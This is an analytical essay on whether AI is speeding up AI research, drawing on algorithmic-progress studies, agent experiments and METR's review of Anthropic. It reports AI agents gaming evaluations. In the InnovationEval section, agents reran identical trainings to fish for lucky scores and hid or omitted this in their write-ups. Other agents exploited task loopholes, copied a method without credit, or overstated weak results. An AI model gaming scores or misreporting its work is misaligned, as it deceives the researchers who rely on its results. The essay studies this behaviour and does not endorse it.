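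Other assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, r is 2.1 and the fourfold gain would be enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the 9% average would not show. If productivity went from twice its original level to four times over the last four of the 16 points, the gain over those points was 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response to extra capability has probably been increasing. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

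Spending shares can change even faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been 1% or less at the start, and an estimate based on it would soon have been badly out of date. Naam's figure of 5 to 10 times is plausible for the loop while people still did much of the research, but it is much weaker evidence about the loop after full automation, when AI would supply all the labour.

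#### Index points and rising costs

Naam also argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of axes. Since each ECI point takes about 15% more effective compute, a graph of ECI points against compute will always show diminishing returns, even if software efficiency is growing faster and faster. The same progress might show no diminishing returns if measured as efficiency. ECI points are useful for graphing progress over time, because steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line and an acceleration as an upward bend, but they are a poor way to judge whether research is becoming less productive in the sense that matters for r.

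However, the choice of scale doesn't explain the factor of 5 to 10. If each point on the index represented a larger improvement, the gain in research effort per point and the effort needed to produce a point would rise by the same proportion.

Unlike Naam, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find in a newer analysis that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending (described in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*). They also conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since r can still be above 1.

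## Experiments on algorithms and on AI research agents

The effects of better ideas and more computing power are hard to separate in historical data because AI companies increased both at the same time. Experiments can hold one fixed. Some researchers have retrained old and new designs to find out where past software gains came from. Others have given AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, a research problem and a budget.

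### Where the efficiency gains came from

A study of hundreds of language models had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain by measuring the contributions of individual components. They took a small transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to perform equally well. The components included the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training, and the method for representing word order.

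Most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, they produced a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

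Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by commercial standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Later improvements to the transformer, by contrast, helped by about the same factor at every size.

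The table extends these trends to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

| Source of the gain | Size at 2023 budgets | Grows with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Other improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | About 3,360 times | |

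The second row is calculated rather than measured in an experiment. In 2020, researchers advised spending extra computation mainly on larger models. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 implied that training data should grow as fast as model size, and following the older advice wastes more computation as the budget grows. The two rows whose gains grow with scale account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate, perhaps because of better data or many small improvements that nobody tested.

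Cunningham and colleagues seem to overstate the evidence when they write that this study shows "conclusively" that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales. The 2023 budgets are more than a million times larger than those of the smallest runs used to fit the trends. LSTMs may also look worse than they are, because few people have worked out how to train large ones. The main result still holds if the gap between the two trends changes by 25%, but the study leaves out reasoning models and everything else since 2023.

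### Why scale matters to a software-only loop

Growth in compute can be mistaken for software progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine companies training the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with computation growing at its historical pace of about fourfold a year. The model's efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer. The algorithm never changes, and with a fixed stock of chips the 63% growth would fall to zero. Estimates of r that count this growth as a return to research are therefore too high.

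If compute stopped growing, software progress would not necessarily fall by 88%. A company that had enough chips for a 2023-sized training run but still used LSTMs would have gained the full 352-fold improvement as soon as someone invented the transformer. By the study's extrapolation, the discoveries of 2012 to 2023 were worth more than 3,000-fold to such a company, but only about 20-fold to a researcher limited to 10¹⁶ operations. To make another gain like that on the same chips, the company would need another invention as important as the transformer. History is a poor guide to how often such inventions occur, because the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone accounted for 72% of the doublings.

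Finding such an invention may be harder than using it. Millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would mostly have to run small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals in small runs but better in large ones. Researchers who saw only the small runs would probably discard such an algorithm.

The counterargument is that researchers can run experiments at several small sizes and extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues did this, and needed only models with fewer than 30 million parameters to find that the transformer's lead was growing. Such experiments also use very little computation. With the computation for one 2023-sized training run, a company could run 130,000 experiments of 10¹⁷ operations each.

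But extrapolation can go wrong. The mistaken advice of 2020 came from a study of small models, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the models' size. Errors also grow with the distance extrapolated. If one design's advantage rises as a power of computation, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the prediction fourfold after a millionfold extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also already knew which two designs to compare, whereas AI researchers would have to pick the next transformer out of thousands of candidates, some of which would look promising by chance.

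Good extrapolation could still save a lot of compute, but it would remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate only if it kept improving.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the roughly twofold speed-up METR found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks. He thinks a bottleneck could still appear later, and he remains worried about algorithms that work only at large scale.

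### Agents on tasks with an automatic score

AI agents do best when a program can score every attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such tests in which agents beat expert humans. One is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, made 153 autonomous runs with 18 models. Each run used eight H200 chips, and some lasted eight days. In early 2026, the AI contributions Cunningham and Shetty described in a similar contest had saved about 1% each, so agents seem to have improved a lot within months.

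Agents can also find improvements on a single chip. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models tried to train an image classifier faster on one A100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made shallow adjustments. Claude Fable 5 went further, although it also exploited loopholes in the task.

This is some evidence that AI can find software gains with little compute. But both tests used very small models, and Prime Intellect is not confident that methods found in its contest would work in real model training. The automatic score also leaves out much of research, because somebody has already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

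### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published and the agent has never seen. The published method, SDPO, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. The score was the agent's improvement over a strong existing method, as a share of SDPO's improvement.

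GPT-5.6 Sol at first seemed to reach 35%, but its method made training much slower. Comparing the two methods after similar training times reduced the figure to 15%, and even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the scores that happened to be high. The best of ten identical runs will score, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, even though nothing has improved. The agents' notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

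Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the answer in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial, uncredited copy of SDPO, which was apparently in its training data. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. None of the models matched the original method, even when they had memorised the paper or Epoch AI gave them its text. Agents can therefore still have difficulty implementing an idea that someone else has already come up with.

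A score of 15% may be better than it sounds, because SDPO is a published success and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too. Without results from ordinary researchers given the same task and 3,000 GPU-hours, we can't tell how far the agents fall below a typical human. The test also covers only one invention. Its clearest finding concerns whether the agents' results can be trusted. If people have to check every result, AI researchers save much less labour than their output suggests.

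### Answering an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research that no program can score. Other groups had done this by sending AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 met the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. But reviewers disagree so much that, when a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

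Kirgis and colleagues instead found two research teams with unpublished papers and gave each team's question to an agent. One question was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. Each team then graded the agent's paper on its question as if it were a conference submission.

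The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents first proposed directions much like those of the human teams, then tested them on small, handmade or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

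Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' papers, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of their credit unspent, although the papers didn't meet the agents' own standards.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. The judges may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems but think the papers were bad enough that the verdicts would stand. To check whether the particular model or the software around it had caused the failures, they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding program, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which are newer than the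 model in the main experiment.

### METR's longer and less tidy tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The older tests were software tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

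The models were worse at judgement than at coding. When they were asked to design new tests of AI, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The first result is more directly relevant to AI research, because METR's own staff design such tests. It also fits what Kirgis and colleagues saw, since an agent that can't tell a useful test from a useless one will struggle to recognise when its own evidence is too weak.

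*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A trend that includes the 2-to-30-minute range overstates how fast the underlying ability improved in that range.

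METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tadepalli's calculation depends on how fast horizons grow, so errors in the horizons themselves should matter less to it. But the doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

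Cheating makes the horizons even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and handled cheating.

### The work still left to people

Across these tests, agents were good at engineering but bad at deciding what it should achieve. People still had to choose the evidence that would answer a question, recognise dead ends and judge whether results were true. In a task model, these human tasks would limit the pace of research once coding is automated.

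Running more agents doesn't easily solve this problem. Suppose one agent-written paper in 50 is good, and an expert needs two days to judge each paper. Finding a good one then takes 100 days of expert work on average, however little the agents cost. AI reviewers could do some of the checking. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, they found many real faults, but the agents couldn't work out how to address them.

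These failures are a reason to expect full automation later, though not necessarily much later. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and stronger models are already replacing the ones in both experiments.

The tests are far less informative about what would happen after full automation. An agent could pass all of them and the feedback loop could still slow down, because each test measures one project at today's level of difficulty. To measure the loop, researchers would have to let agents build a better model, use that model to build the next one with the same chips, and see whether each round took less time than the last. The post about the image classifier calls an experiment in which a model creates the next generation "prohibitively expensive".

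The tests also provide little evidence about compute bottlenecks, because an agent that leaves half of its budget unused wouldn't do better with a larger one. Poor judgement was the main limit on these agents, and a shortage of experiments might become the main limit only after their judgement improves.

### Varying the compute budget

Ho and Whitfill have proposed testing the compute question more directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many good algorithms, a software-only explosion would look much more plausible. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

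Varying the amount of labour as well would give an estimate of σ. The table shows how much research effort should rise with extra labour in teams with different budgets, using the formula from the fixed-compute models with equal weights on labour and compute.

| σ | 4 times the labour, ordinary compute | 4 times the labour, 4 times the compute in both teams | 100 times the labour, ordinary compute | 100 times the labour, 100 times the compute in both teams |
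|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 50 times |
| 0.83 | 1.9 times | 2.1 times | 5.9 times | 17 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 30 times | 3.3 times |

If labour and compute are complements, extra researchers help more where compute is plentiful. An experiment that varied the number of researchers fourfold might distinguish an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 from one of 2. It would have almost no chance of distinguishing 0.83 from 1, because research results vary too much from project to project. That difference matters because a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort only if σ is below 1. Varying the number of researchers a hundredfold would be much more informative, but no one could hire enough of them.

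AI agents would make such an experiment affordable, since a company can run a hundred copies of an agent as easily as one. The copies would have to be capable enough to use the compute well, unlike the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, and different enough that they didn't all try the same idea. Even then, the result would apply to models of the size tested and might not hold for models near the frontier.

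Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison is a small test of this kind. OpenRSI, an early-stage project building research tests with much bigger budgets, may provide a larger one. In one planned task, agents would try to improve on a human training recipe across models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with 18,432 H100-hours per run. That is about six times the GPU time in InnovationEval, and the largest model would be nearly 90 times the size of Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer.

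Testing an algorithm at the frontier requires a frontier training run, so only a few companies can do it. These companies may also be able to learn something useful from their existing records, without a new experiment. A company could count how many ideas that worked in small runs also worked in its largest ones, and check whether its predictions from small runs have become more accurate over time. In Forethought's podcast episode on bottlenecks, Davidson and Tillman discuss the case for making such internal data public.

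## Observations from inside AI companies and software firms

AI companies' internal records are the best evidence on whether AI research is already speeding up, and in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its records. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous.

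### How much faster

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast in the year from October 2025 as in the 19 months before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR based its estimate partly on this index. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

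That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the doubling comes from a misleading starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would be a reason to keep the higher figure. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

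Data from public models alone could also fit an unchanged trend. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models, but the pace of progress could have been the same before and after it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might be temporary if Anthropic had used unusually large amounts of compute, and leaked information pointed to a new, larger type of model.

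METR's access to unreleased models makes this less likely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models continued the faster trend, and that recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

The unreleased models are evidence against a single jump in capability, but not against a one-time increase in the rate of progress, which would produce this kind of lasting change in the trend.

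### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. METR is much less certain about this than about compute. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

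Based on the interviews, both kinds of cause could be at work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Davidson adds that training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, meant that the same research effort produced more AI progress.

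AI was still helping researchers more than replacing them. METR reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". This fits the experiments in which agents did the engineering well but chose and judged research badly.

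#### What a doubled pace implies about labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Researchers mainly improve software, while part of AI progress comes from larger training runs. If software used to supply half of all progress and compute growth hasn't changed, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ is 1, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour.

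Cotra gives a range of four to nine times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She then raises her estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. The estimate refers to researchers doing everything ten times as quickly, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

Her calculation assumes that σ is 1. The table repeats it for lower values of σ, again with equal weights on labour and compute and with software supplying half of the earlier progress. It attributes the whole acceleration to labour.

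| Overall pace compared with before | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9 times the labour | 4 times | 3.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | Impossible | 26 times | 12 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | Impossible | More than 500,000 times | 56 times | 25 times |

The middle row supports Davidson's conclusion that the speed-up rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks. If σ were 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, so it could not triple the pace of software progress. But the top row fits every value of σ in the table. The evidence against a severe bottleneck therefore depends on whether Anthropic's pace rose about 2-fold or only 1.4-fold, and METR's data don't show which.

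In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the poll figure were exact, it would fit a σ of 0.83 about as well as a σ of 1, and Cotra's estimate is too rough for the agreement between the two figures to mean much.

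### Bottlenecks and the missing evidence

METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent Anthropic from accelerating further, a finding that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) applies to the next year. This is useful evidence against the view that progress is about to stall for lack of data or experiments. It has limited relevance to a software-only explosion because Anthropic expects to have many more chips next year and its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. A bottleneck could still appear soon after its supply of chips stops growing.

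Readers also have to take the finding largely on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR says that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions. Much of what METR saw also had several plausible interpretations.

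Anthropic says that the redactions protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, since competitors would value a description of what makes research faster. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can judge whether it removed more than it needed to.

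METR disclosed several other limits. It did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving capabilities and safety work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for future access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could jeopardise it.

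These are reasons to be less confident in the conclusion, but not to dismiss it. According to Mowshowitz, METR staff had not expected to find much acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who change their minds after seeing confidential evidence are somewhat more persuasive than people who already held the view.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

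Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the report's private version and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. The private version was closer to METR's view, with a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up, and described a higher figure than twofold as plausible.

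The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The fastest earlier rate is a harder baseline to beat than METR's, which is March 2024 to October 2025, because Anthropic made relatively slow progress for part of that period.

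Anthropic also publishes much larger figures for parts of its work. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. It also reports that on an internal test of making training code run faster, the speedup rose from about threefold with a model from May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview.

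A 52-fold gain on one piece of code is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, because that code is only one of many things a company has to improve. The gain was also measured on a test with a clear score, where AI does best.

Staff surveys are hard to interpret for other reasons. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at estimating such effects. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the later survey, in which staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and asks Anthropic to say exactly what the number measures and whether the company believes it. A fourfold gain could mean that people finish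 their old work in a quarter of the time, or that they produce four times as much, including things they would not previously have thought worth doing.

OpenAI's most striking figure is the 100-fold growth in the share of its research compute that runs coding models internally. This measures how much AI labour the company uses, but not how much faster its models are improving, because a company could use a hundred times as much AI labour and still wait just as long for its experiments.

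### Google DeepMind's different answer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

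In an interview on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, appeared to contradict this. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more help from AI every year to maintain its old pace, just as chip designers needed more and more help from their tools. AI could then be responsible for much of the progress while the trend stayed straight. Something may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely.

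The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic could be real. About 12% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed no human steering or contribution, while AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August with only high-level supervision. These percentages measure different things, so the actual gap may be larger or smaller. But in a task model, even a modest difference in the automated share can noticeably change the pace.

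Differences in measurement could explain much of the remaining gap between companies' results. Each company uses its own index, and Anthropic's result is sensitive to the choice of models and to its slow stretch before late 2025. If progress across the industry had really sped up by a factor of about 1.4, one company could reasonably report a doubling and another a steady pace. Google DeepMind may also have already been improving quickly in 2024 and 2025, which would make its pace harder to double.

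Commercial motives are a less satisfying explanation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a story about rapid self-improvement could attract investors, but its public report gave the lower estimate and METR argued for the higher one. Anthropic also had a reason to understate its acceleration, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

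The combined revenue of AI companies can grow at an increasing rate even if no individual company's growth speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If both companies keep growing at those rates, Anthropic's share of the total increases and the combined growth rate rises towards tenfold.

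### More code than software

Ordinary software firms adopted the same coding tools, and some are easier to study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

The unchanged share of reverted code is reassuring, because careless work should eventually be reverted. However, a developer told to double output can split the same work into smaller pull requests. The doubling is therefore more an upper limit on the gain than a measure of it, unless the average change stayed as large and as useful as before.

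According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck would produce this pattern. Before a team can release a program, people have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what fails. If AI speeds up only the coding, unfinished work collects at the next stage. By Amdahl's law, making one part of a job 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole job by 30% if that part originally took about 36% of the time. In that case, even infinitely fast coding would speed up releases by only 56%.

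The calculation is rough, partly because 180% is the top of a range. Other explanations are possible. Teams may put more into each release, extra activity may be experiments that developers never meant to publish, and new habits may take time to affect finished products. Downloads also depend on how much software people want, which AI can't increase just by writing more of it.

Randomised experiments would separate these explanations better, but they have become hard to run. METR's first experiment found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part in the next one because they didn't want to work without AI. The people most helped by AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured gain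 too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time they spent on each task.

The same narrowing appears inside Anthropic, although its figures come from different months and methods.

| Setting | What was counted | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of their speed at their own work | About 12 times |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer | 8 times |
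| Anthropic | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times |
| Company studied by He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | 2 times |
| Software studied by Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Coding activity | Up to 2.8 times |
| Software studied by Demirer, Musolff and Yang | Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains are smaller when measured closer to the finished product. This drop may be smaller in AI research than in commercial software, because a better algorithm can contribute to the next model without first having customers. But it still has to be tested in experiments, and someone has to decide which results to believe.

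### Reading a doubled pace

If METR is even roughly right, sceptics can no longer argue that AI has not visibly sped up AI research. The doubling is also a reason to expect full automation sooner, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards with a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson splits the feedback loop into three links and updates his view of each based on METR's findings. More capable AI seems to add much more research labour than he had thought. Extra labour seems to increase total research effort somewhat more than he had thought, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. Extra effort seems to improve capability slightly more than he had thought. Anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour has to explain the faster progress through one of the other two links. He now considers an explosion moderately more likely than before but thinks it "could go either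 way".

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold gives a similarly mixed answer. Their loop sustains itself if each extra point on the capabilities index raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above the model they took as a starting point, and Anthropic's best internal model in October was presumably further ahead. If AI had made researchers ten times as fast by then, and labour and compute are weighted equally, research effort would have risen 3.2-fold. That is at most about 7.5% per point, half the threshold. But if the speed-up rose from fourfold to tenfold within the last three points, which an 18-month average can't show, the most recent gains would be just above the threshold.

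More optimistic and more frightening forecasts assume the acceleration will continue. Cotra writes that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz says much the same about full recursive self-improvement. These forecasts depend mostly on the acceleration compounding, and one doubling of the pace doesn't show that another will follow.

Just maintaining the doubled pace would take much more research labour each year. Suppose software used to improve threefold a year and now completes three times as many doublings, so it improves 27-fold a year. If r is 1, research effort also has to grow 27-fold a year. With compute tripling each year and equal weights on compute and labour, research labour would have to grow 243-fold a year, or ninefold if r is 2. Hiring can't supply either increase, so AI would have to, partly through better models and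 partly through more chips to run them on. If AI's contribution stopped growing, the pace would fall, and the 2026 speed-up would prove temporary.

### What the data for 2027 would have to show

A second year at twice the old pace would make it less likely that the speedup was just a short burst, and would suggest high returns to research, a rapidly growing AI workforce, or both. It would still not be a self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the pace to keep rising.

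Benchmark scores could detect a rise in Anthropic's pace only if it were large. Suppose the pace in the year to October 2027 is three times the old rate, with proportionally the same uncertainty as METR's estimate. The interval would then run from about 2.4 to 4.4, overlapping the present interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At five times the old rate, it would run from about 3.9 to 7.4, with no overlap. METR already considers Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated, so the comparison would require harder ones, preferably including the messy tasks that the present estimate leaves out.

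Comparing the growth in research labour with the change in pace would be more informative than looking at the pace alone. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers another ten times as productive, the middle row of the table above implies that overall progress would rise from 2 times the old pace to about 5.2 times if σ is 1, 3.6 times if σ is 0.83, and 2.6 times if σ is 0.7. These figures don't allow for ideas getting harder to find. A large increase in labour with little change in pace would be the clearest sign yet of a compute bottleneck.

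None of this would distinguish a software-only explosion from a software-biased one, because Anthropic's compute will probably grow throughout the year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but the acceleration may still need compute to keep growing at its usual rate.

To get closer to an answer, a company could train a model each quarter with its latest methods and exactly the compute it used for one in 2025, then record the score. If these models improved faster every quarter, software progress would be accelerating even without larger training runs. If only the largest runs improved faster, the new methods would depend on scale. The company would also have to limit some teams to the experiment compute they had in 2025, because otherwise the better methods could still be the result of growing compute.

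Anthropic probably has some of these measurements, because METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress there. The company redacted those estimates. Unless Anthropic or a competitor publishes such figures, outsiders will have to judge the loop mainly from benchmark scores, chip purchases and the conclusions of the few evaluators who have seen more.
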